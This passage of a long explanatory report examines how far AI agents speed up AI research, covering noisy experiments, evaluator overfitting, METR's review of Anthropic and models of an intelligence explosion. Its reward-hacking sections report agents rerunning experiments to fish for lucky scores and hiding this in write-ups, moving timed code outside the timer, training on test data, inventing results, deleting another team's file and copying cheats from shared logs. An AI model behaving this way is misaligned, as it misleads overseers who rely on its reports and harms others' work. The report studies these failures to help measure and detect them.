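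Smaller gains need more repeated runs to confirm. For a gain to be twice the standard error of the comparison, each version needs about 8 × (σ / gain)² runs, where σ is the standard deviation of results across runs of the same version.

| True gain ÷ noise | Runs of each version | Time on one GPU at 12 runs an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 20 minutes |
| 1 | 8 | 1.3 hours |
| 0.5 | 32 | 5.3 hours |
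| 0.25 | 128 | 21 hours |

Gains usually shrink as a search goes on, so a careful agent has to use a growing share of its compute to confirm them. Repeats are independent, so 16 GPUs could run them in parallel and finish the 5.3-hour comparison in 20 minutes. But few teams could afford to repeat a four-day run on a large cluster 32 times.

Agents sometimes exploit luck on purpose. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test called InnovationEval, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new method for further training a language model. Epoch AI compared their results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. When they struggled to make progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning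 saved versions of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them in its own. Without these lucky gains, Fable 5's method produced no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the published method's gain in a similar training time, apparently by reusing techniques it already knew.

### Overfitting to the evaluator

Rerunning an experiment with new random numbers doesn't reveal whether a gain depends on the particular questions in the test. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 versions of a model, each of which would answer half of all possible questions correctly. On a test of 1,000 questions, their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so the best version scores about 55%. It would score 55% again on the same questions, but about 50% on 1,000 new ones. The search has overfitted to the evaluator, meaning it has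 selected for success on that one test. Real versions of a model tend to get the same questions right, so the exaggeration is usually smaller.

Earlier agents for Kaggle contests seemed to overfit, as their results on the real test got worse as the search continued. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced the problem by letting AIRA2's agents split the data and report their own scores. They then tried a stricter procedure, dividing the labelled examples into three fixed sets before the search began. The agents could train on the first set, which held 80% of the examples. A separate program scored every solution on the second set, which held 10%, and returned only the score. The program kept the last 10% out of the search and used it only to choose the final solution.

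| Average position on the human leaderboards | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden evaluator | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The fall from 56.8 to 56.3 is well within the margin of error, but the gap between the two rows grew from 15 points to almost 20. (The paper's text gives slightly smaller benefits of 13.0 and 18.4 points.) The stricter procedure did better even though its agents had a fifth less training data.

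The set held back for the final choice contributed little to this. Choosing the final solution by its score on the second set worked almost as well, and results on the real test kept improving, which would not have happened if the search had seriously overfitted. The researchers blame inconsistent scoring instead. When each agent splits the data in its own way, a poor solution can get an easy split and beat a better one. In some cases, a bug in an agent's scoring code gave a bad solution a perfect score, and no correctly scored solution could then replace it.

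Even with the new procedure, choosing solutions by their real test scores would have raised the result by about 4 points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that true overfitting could still appear when agents have more compute. Keeping a held-back set takes little effort and helps guard against that, but it stops being useful if researchers consult it after every round, because it then becomes part of the search.

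### Agents that cheat

An agent can also raise its score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarises tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives two examples from AI research tasks. In the first, the model had to speed up a training program. It moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the timer measured almost nothing. In the second, it had to build a forecasting model. It found the evaluator's test data and used it for training. Retesting would not expose either trick, because both work every time. Scoring on data that the agent couldn't reach would have exposed only the second.

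In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

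If each run has the same independent chance of cheating, these rates imply the following for a batch of unattended experiments:

| Model | Rate per run | Chance of at least one cheat in 10 runs | In 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Keeping only the best result makes even a low rate of cheating more serious. If cheating produces a higher score than any honest attempt, a loop that keeps the best of 100 results would end up with a cheating result more than half the time, even with GPT-6.2 Astra. A person who has time to inspect only a few runs should therefore start with the highest scores.

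The table is only a rough guide to research. Some tasks offer no easy way to cheat, and on others an agent that has found a loophole may use it in every run. Gray Swan also counts actions that would not raise a research score. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. The rates are imprecise too. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it sells private ones to AI developers.

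Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's attempts. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. The habit carried over to new problems. When shown an empty record of others' attempts, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat being accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

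Shared logs helped Ning and colleagues' agents find many more improvements, but these results show that when a log describes a rejected cheat, other agents can copy it. A team may need to remove cheats from the log instead of marking them as failures.

Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks and checked 1,518 attempts individually. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly, so a team relying on the pass rate would have overestimated them by more than half. The strictest instructions cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more when told not to, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the software that ran the test.

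Researchers can't fully rely on automatic detection either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its figures on cheating as lower bounds because the language model that reviewed the attempts may have missed some. Asking the agents doesn't help much, since models in the institute's tests called their own cheating wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes a more dependable method, in which designers plant known loopholes in a task so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This shows how prone a model is to cheating, but it doesn't detect the use of loopholes nobody knew about, which matter most in real research.

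### Research without a single score

A researcher who asks why a method works, or whether a problem has a solution, has no single number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such questions. They took the central questions of two papers under review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not yet public. The agents could not look up the answers, and the people who had spent months on the same questions could judge the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

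The first question was how to describe and control a chatbot's personality. The second was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, GPUs for experiments and full internet access. It could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to several AI reviewers. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

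| | Chatbot personality | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |

The agents did the engineering well. They repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote literature reviews that impressed the authors. Before seeing the results, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own.

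The agents went wrong in interpreting their experiments. The agent working on the personality question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five hours, following a quick positive test. The agent working on the other question tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets and dropped them all within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Neither agent started again, although both had time left and had spent less than half of their language-model budgets. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims.

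Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the lead agent caught every case. The agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, so their failure came from poor research taste rather than dishonesty.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. They were also co-authors of the study, and one member of its core team had helped write the second of the original papers. A fault in the harness forced the agents to restart with less of their earlier context, 14 times in one run and five in the other. The researchers disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and that this could have affected the study's design and their reading of the logs.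 Their co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had stuck to an early conclusion. The team released the reviews and, for the paper that is now public, the agent's logs, so that others can judge.

In Nature Portfolio's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, an expert replies that the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter harness would solve some of the problems. Kirgis and colleagues had partly tested this by repeating the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. That agent improved on the first by using real data of the right kind, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced no new contribution. A fault in one harness therefore probably doesn't explain the lack of a new contribution, although the team spent less time adapting the second harness.

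Newer tests support the same conclusion. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, describes 135 papers that nine agents wrote to follow up on work by scientists at American national laboratories. None met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that in November 2026 five models fell below the target on 25 machine-learning challenges that required them to design their own experiments and measures.

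InnovationEval also included newer models that had probably seen the published method in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding that method without acknowledging it, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the paper's result, so knowing the method was not enough. The same was true in ResearchGym when agents received the central idea. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

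### The burden of checking

If people have to check everything agents produce, checking becomes one of the slow steps that limit the research cycle. In the earlier example, an agent shortened a ten-day cycle to 5.6 days. If the researcher then spends a day checking the agent's code and analysis, the cycle takes 6.6 days and the speed-up falls from 1.8 to 1.5 times. With many agents, the limit is the time people have for checking. A researcher who needs two hours per result can check only 20 in a working week, however many the agents finish.

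Real checks can take much longer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), an essay about the shadow evaluations, reports that the researchers spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. They spent much of that time finding out why the agents failed, which an ordinary reviewer could skip. But Owen and Bye also had to examine every submission in detail, because the write-ups made useless methods look effective.

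Human review is unreliable even without AI. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that get in.

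AI reviewers are fast enough to read everything. In the shadow evaluations, they found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but buried the serious ones among minor complaints. One tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied too much on its verdict. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, though its usual verdict of "weak reject" was more lenient than the experts' verdicts. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether that reviewer would have recognised a good one.

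An imperfect reviewer can still save a lot of work. Suppose agents report 1,000 improvements, of which 20 are real, and an AI reviewer approves 90% of the real ones and 10% of the others. That leaves people with 116 results to check instead of 1,000, 18 of them real and 98 false. Only 16% of the approved results are real, so people still have to check them. A second reviewer with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would leave about 16 real improvements and 10 false ones. If both reviewers are copies of one model, they will probably make the same mistakes, and the second will remove far fewer of the false results.

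Mathematics offers a much better kind of check. An agent can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that every step follows from the ones before. The program can reject any number of faulty proofs without taking up anyone's time. People only have to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem to make sure the agent proved what they meant. Some engineering claims can be proved this way too, such as the claim that a faster circuit always gives the same output as the old one. No proof can establish that a new training recipe will produce a better model, so researchers still have to train the model and measure it.

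## How much faster AI research has become

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR examined the company for eleven weeks and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be roughly right, because improving models also takes computing power, which faster researchers do not add. Companies publish plenty of data on how much their agents do, less on which tasks the agents complete, and very little on progress.

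### More agents and more experiments

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 workdays means 24.8 agent-hours, including agents that run in parallel and agents that other agents start. An agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed test adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finishing a project.

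Spending rose even faster. In August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. According to the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the median had since reached $2,400 a day.

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output than hours or dollars. In August, experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that use of its coding agent increased as well, but also that its computing power had grown significantly. If a company doubles its chips and each researcher runs twice as many experiments, the agents may have contributed nothing. Experiments per chip would better measure the agents' contribution, although researchers could raise that number too by running smaller experiments.

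OpenAI also saw signs that agents were removing delays. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and attendance fell at several teams' help sessions. One team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what the agents wrote, so people continued to make the decisions that Owen's interviewees considered most important.

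A safety restriction provided some evidence that OpenAI's researchers had more experiments to run than their chips could handle. On 7 August, the company found early signs that its Astra models might be dangerously good at hacking, and it moved work on them to more secure systems. Over the next week, the GPUs assigned to Astra in reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. Those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the GPUs. If chips had been plentiful, researchers could already have been running the other work. However, the GPU figures don't show whether the replacement experiments were as useful as the ones they replaced.

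### Which tasks agents complete

In *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimates that when people gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. The same report puts the success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

An agent can save time even if it fails at more than half of its tasks. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and she spends half an hour giving it to an agent and checking the result. If the agent fails, she does the whole task herself.

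| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Speed-up on this task |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.1 |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 |

An agent with a 23% success rate saves the researcher hardly any time, while one with a 46% success rate saves her almost 30%. If checking took an hour and a half instead of half an hour, the agent with the 46% success rate would make her slightly slower.

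The mix of tasks may also have changed between March and October, because researchers choose which ones to delegate. They may have given agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress, or learned to avoid tasks agents do badly, which would exaggerate it. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It also found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

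In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. If the work would otherwise have taken 26% of their time, and supervising it took none, they could do 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as much as before. The real gain could be smaller if Claude led extra projects that people would not otherwise have done, or larger if it also helped with the other 74%. Anthropic's models may also rate Claude's work too generously.

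### From eight times the code to a faster researcher

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Merged code has been added to the company's shared software, so the count excludes abandoned drafts. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

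One standard model that gives this result treats research work as a combination of code and everything else:

R = C^s × O^(1 − s)

R is the researcher's output, C is code, O is other work, and s is the share of her time that coding took before AI. In this model, she gets the most done if she keeps dividing her time the same way after coding becomes faster. She then produces eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, so R rises by a factor of 8^s, or about e^(2s). Her output doubles if coding took a third of her time, and rises to 2.8 times its earlier level if coding took half.

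The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between code and other work. The table gives the researcher's speed-up for other elasticities, always with eight times as much code.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| A third | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Half | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Two thirds | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

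The elasticity of substitution between code and other work makes surprisingly little difference to the estimated speedup. When extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers have little reason to produce more of it, so if they still produced eight times as much, coding must have become far more than eight times faster. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a third of their time spent coding, it must have become about 34 times faster. The additional time saved almost offsets the lower value of the extra code.

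The argument depends much more on how much time researchers spent coding. All eight of Owen's interviewees said engineering and debugging could take a lot of time, so a third of their time is plausible. But Anthropic's figure is for engineers, and researchers may spend less of their day writing code.

A line of code may also be worth less than it was in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase is fourfold, and a researcher who spent a third of her time coding becomes 1.6 times as productive instead of 2. To reach Kwa's threshold of 2, she would have to have spent half her time coding. *My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, also gave a lower estimate, about 1.6 for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic.

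### Why direct tests have become difficult

One way to measure how AI affects researchers' speed is to allow it on a randomly chosen subset of their tasks and compare the times. METR did this with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that AI made them about 20% slower. It began a second trial that August with more developers and newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data were unreliable.

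Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefited most were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would have underestimated the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. When a developer runs several agents at once, it is also hard to say how long any single task took.

Asking people how much faster they work is easier but less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and judged it weak evidence because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The 12-fold estimate from October is even weaker evidence, since it came from Anthropic staff's emoji reactions to informal polls on Slack, a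 workplace chat program.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure progress in the models instead. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's records and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team had data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let METR use its models for free. The team could not try unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline the team's requests.

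The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The index combines many benchmark results into a single score, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most of the company's employees got access.

After October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads the recent trend on METR's chart as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year earlier.

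The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other methods of analysis, such as assuming different difficulties for the benchmark tasks, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

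METR also used evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks have answers that a program or a language model can grade. The shadow evaluations in the previous section showed that agents can be much weaker at research without a clear score, so progress on open-ended work may have sped up less.

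#### A sudden jump or a faster trend?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers it defensible to read the scores for public models alone as a single jump, but not once unreleased models are included. A company can get a one-time jump by training a larger model without doing research any faster, and Anthropic's Mythos models were much larger and more capable than the Opus models before them.

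The two explanations can also be combined. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the one before, fits the chart. On that reading, research still sped up, but by less than METR's main estimate, and some of the year's progress was a one-time gain.

#### The missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Outsiders can therefore examine and debate the benchmark trend, but must rely on METR's judgement for much of the rest.

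METR disclosed two other facts that bear on its independence. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had also received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

The assessment shows that Anthropic's public statements lagged behind its private ones. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up of less than a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic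 is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it might soon meet the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration. The policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, thinks Anthropic has already met the definition.

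### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence for this, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to build, and that they now tried far more.

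The research speed-up counts only AI's contribution, so it is smaller than the total acceleration if other factors also sped up progress. If the rate of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2 times the earlier one. The research speed-up is then 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

| Total acceleration | AI supplied half the increase | AI supplied 80% | AI supplied all of it |
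|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3 |

These figures slightly underestimate the full effect of AI, because Anthropic's researchers were already using it to some extent during the earlier period.

The blogger nostalgebraist has proposed a rival explanation for the benchmark trend. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies started training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. In a comment on METR's report, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) attributes the 2024 change mainly to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled only in late 2025, so the company may have benefited from the same training method a year or so later.

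This explanation is plausible for the start of Anthropic's acceleration, where METR also suspects other causes. It is harder to assess for October 2026. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year, but that alone is not evidence that AI is responsible, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted well beyond 2024. The evidence that Anthropic redacted includes METR's reasons for thinking AI is responsible.

### How fast researchers would have to be

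If AI did double overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains this in two steps. Models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. Since compute grew no faster than before, algorithms had to supply the whole acceleration. If they had supplied half of the earlier progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

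0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

If they had supplied two thirds, the figure would be 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because AI may not explain the whole acceleration.

Better algorithms, in turn, need both research labour and experiment compute. If the two have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of one, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times as much, since faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. She compares this to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, because hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect.

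The same steps also work in reverse, from a faster researcher to faster progress. The table assumes that half of the earlier progress came from algorithms, and it does not account for new ideas becoming harder to find.

| Researcher speed-up | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress | Overall progress if compute has a weight of two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
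| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Reaching Kwa's threshold of 2 would therefore speed up overall progress by only about 20%. Kwa used code from the second quarter and counted only help with coding, so his argument doesn't conflict with a higher figure for October. As Cotra points out, the 12-fold estimate from Anthropic's staff fits METR's doubling, but only with equal weights. With the higher weight for compute that Ho and Whitfill use, overall progress would not double even if researchers did work 12 times faster.

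### Google DeepMind's different result

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) covers a report in which Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. This suggests that capable agents alone are not enough to double the pace of progress. The company said its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. It also said that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

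The News International reported a different view in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the Google DeepMind chief, said a major factor in the lab's recent gains was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. The October report is better evidence of the pace of progress because it rests on a measured trend.

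Google DeepMind may have used its agents less effectively than Anthropic, or started using them later. Or perhaps both companies gained from AI, and Anthropic's scores rose faster partly because it was catching up on reasoning models.

An index that keeps rising at its usual rate doesn't rule out a small speed-up. If an index normally rises by 15 points a year, as Anthropic's did before October 2025, a 1.2-fold speed-up would add only 1.5 points in six months. That is slightly less than the gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points that dprkay found in METR's data between what seem to be early and later versions of the same model. A doubling would add 7.5 points in the same time and be much harder to miss.

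## Whether faster AI research speeds itself up further

If AI helps a company build a better model, that model can do more of the research on the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Cunningham and colleagues quote him as saying that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

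Faster AI research does not guarantee runaway progress, because each improvement uses up an idea and the next one may be harder to find. Progress speeds up only if AI researchers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, but the company was also adding staff and chips, so the finding doesn't show whether progress would keep speeding up without those additions.

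### When the loop accelerates

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simple example. One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows down. If those two doublings needed only 3 and 4.5 papers, they would take 1.5 months and just over one month, so progress would speed up.

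The general version uses the equation from the discussion of parallel research. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model of the same ability needs half as much computing power. Its growth rate is proportional to L^λ × A^(−β), where L is research labour, λ is the parallelisation penalty, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, L grows in proportion to A, and

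growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Let r = λ/β. If r is above one, the exponent is positive, so growth gets faster as A rises. If r is exactly one, growth is steady, and if r is below one, it slows down. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, that is 0.71 times as long when r is 1.5, and 1.23 times as long when r is 0.7.

| Doubling | Days at r = 1.5 | Days at r = 1 | Days at r = 0.7 |
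|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 71 | 100 | 123 |
| Third | 50 | 100 | 152 |
| Fourth | 35 | 100 | 187 |
| Fifth | 25 | 100 | 230 |
| All five | 281 | 500 | 791 |

If r stayed at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into 341 days. There must be some limit to what software can do on a given set of chips, so r has to fall eventually.

Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below one. Forethought considers a case where the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7. With no parallelisation penalty (λ = 1), each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought roughly estimates that this would match the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware combined.

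The equation so far leaves out experiment compute. Suppose compute has two thirds of the weight in research and labour has one third, with an elasticity of substitution of one. If the number of chips is fixed, research input grows only as the cube root of labour, and

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ/3 − β)

This cuts r by two-thirds. An r of 1.5 becomes 0.5, so each doubling takes 41% longer than the last instead of 29% less time. Progress would accelerate only if the original r were above three. If the elasticity is below one, the fixed supply of chips caps research input, and growth eventually slows whatever the value of r.

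### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the number of times software efficiency doubled in the past by the number of times research effort doubled over the same period. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r is 1.5. Forethought collected estimates, most of them by Epoch AI, for several kinds of software.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
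| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition, where the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. It is especially cautious about the last figure because it comes from comparing typical gains in algorithms with the growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

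Forethought then raises the estimates of r by up to a factor of two to account for improvements made after the main stage of training, and by perhaps another factor of two because models become more capable as well as cheaper. That gives a range of about 1 to 4. But these estimates come from a period when the number of chips kept growing. More chips allowed more experiments, and each new scale of computing may have offered easy improvements that nobody had looked for before. For a fixed number of chips, Forethought lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2, so progress could either slow down or accelerate.

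Ho and Whitfill reached a lower figure with data on OpenAI. They estimated that its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency across the field grew about threefold. With two thirds of the weight on compute, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, so

r = ln 3 / ln 3.2 ≈ 0.95

With a fixed number of chips, this falls to about 0.3. They also estimated r from the number of published papers. Those central values were above one, but dividing them by three puts them all below one as well.

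Ho and Whitfill don't trust either method. Counting papers on language processing misses ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer's residual connections, which let information skip past layers, drew heavily on work in computer vision. Data from one company leave out the academic research that the company uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

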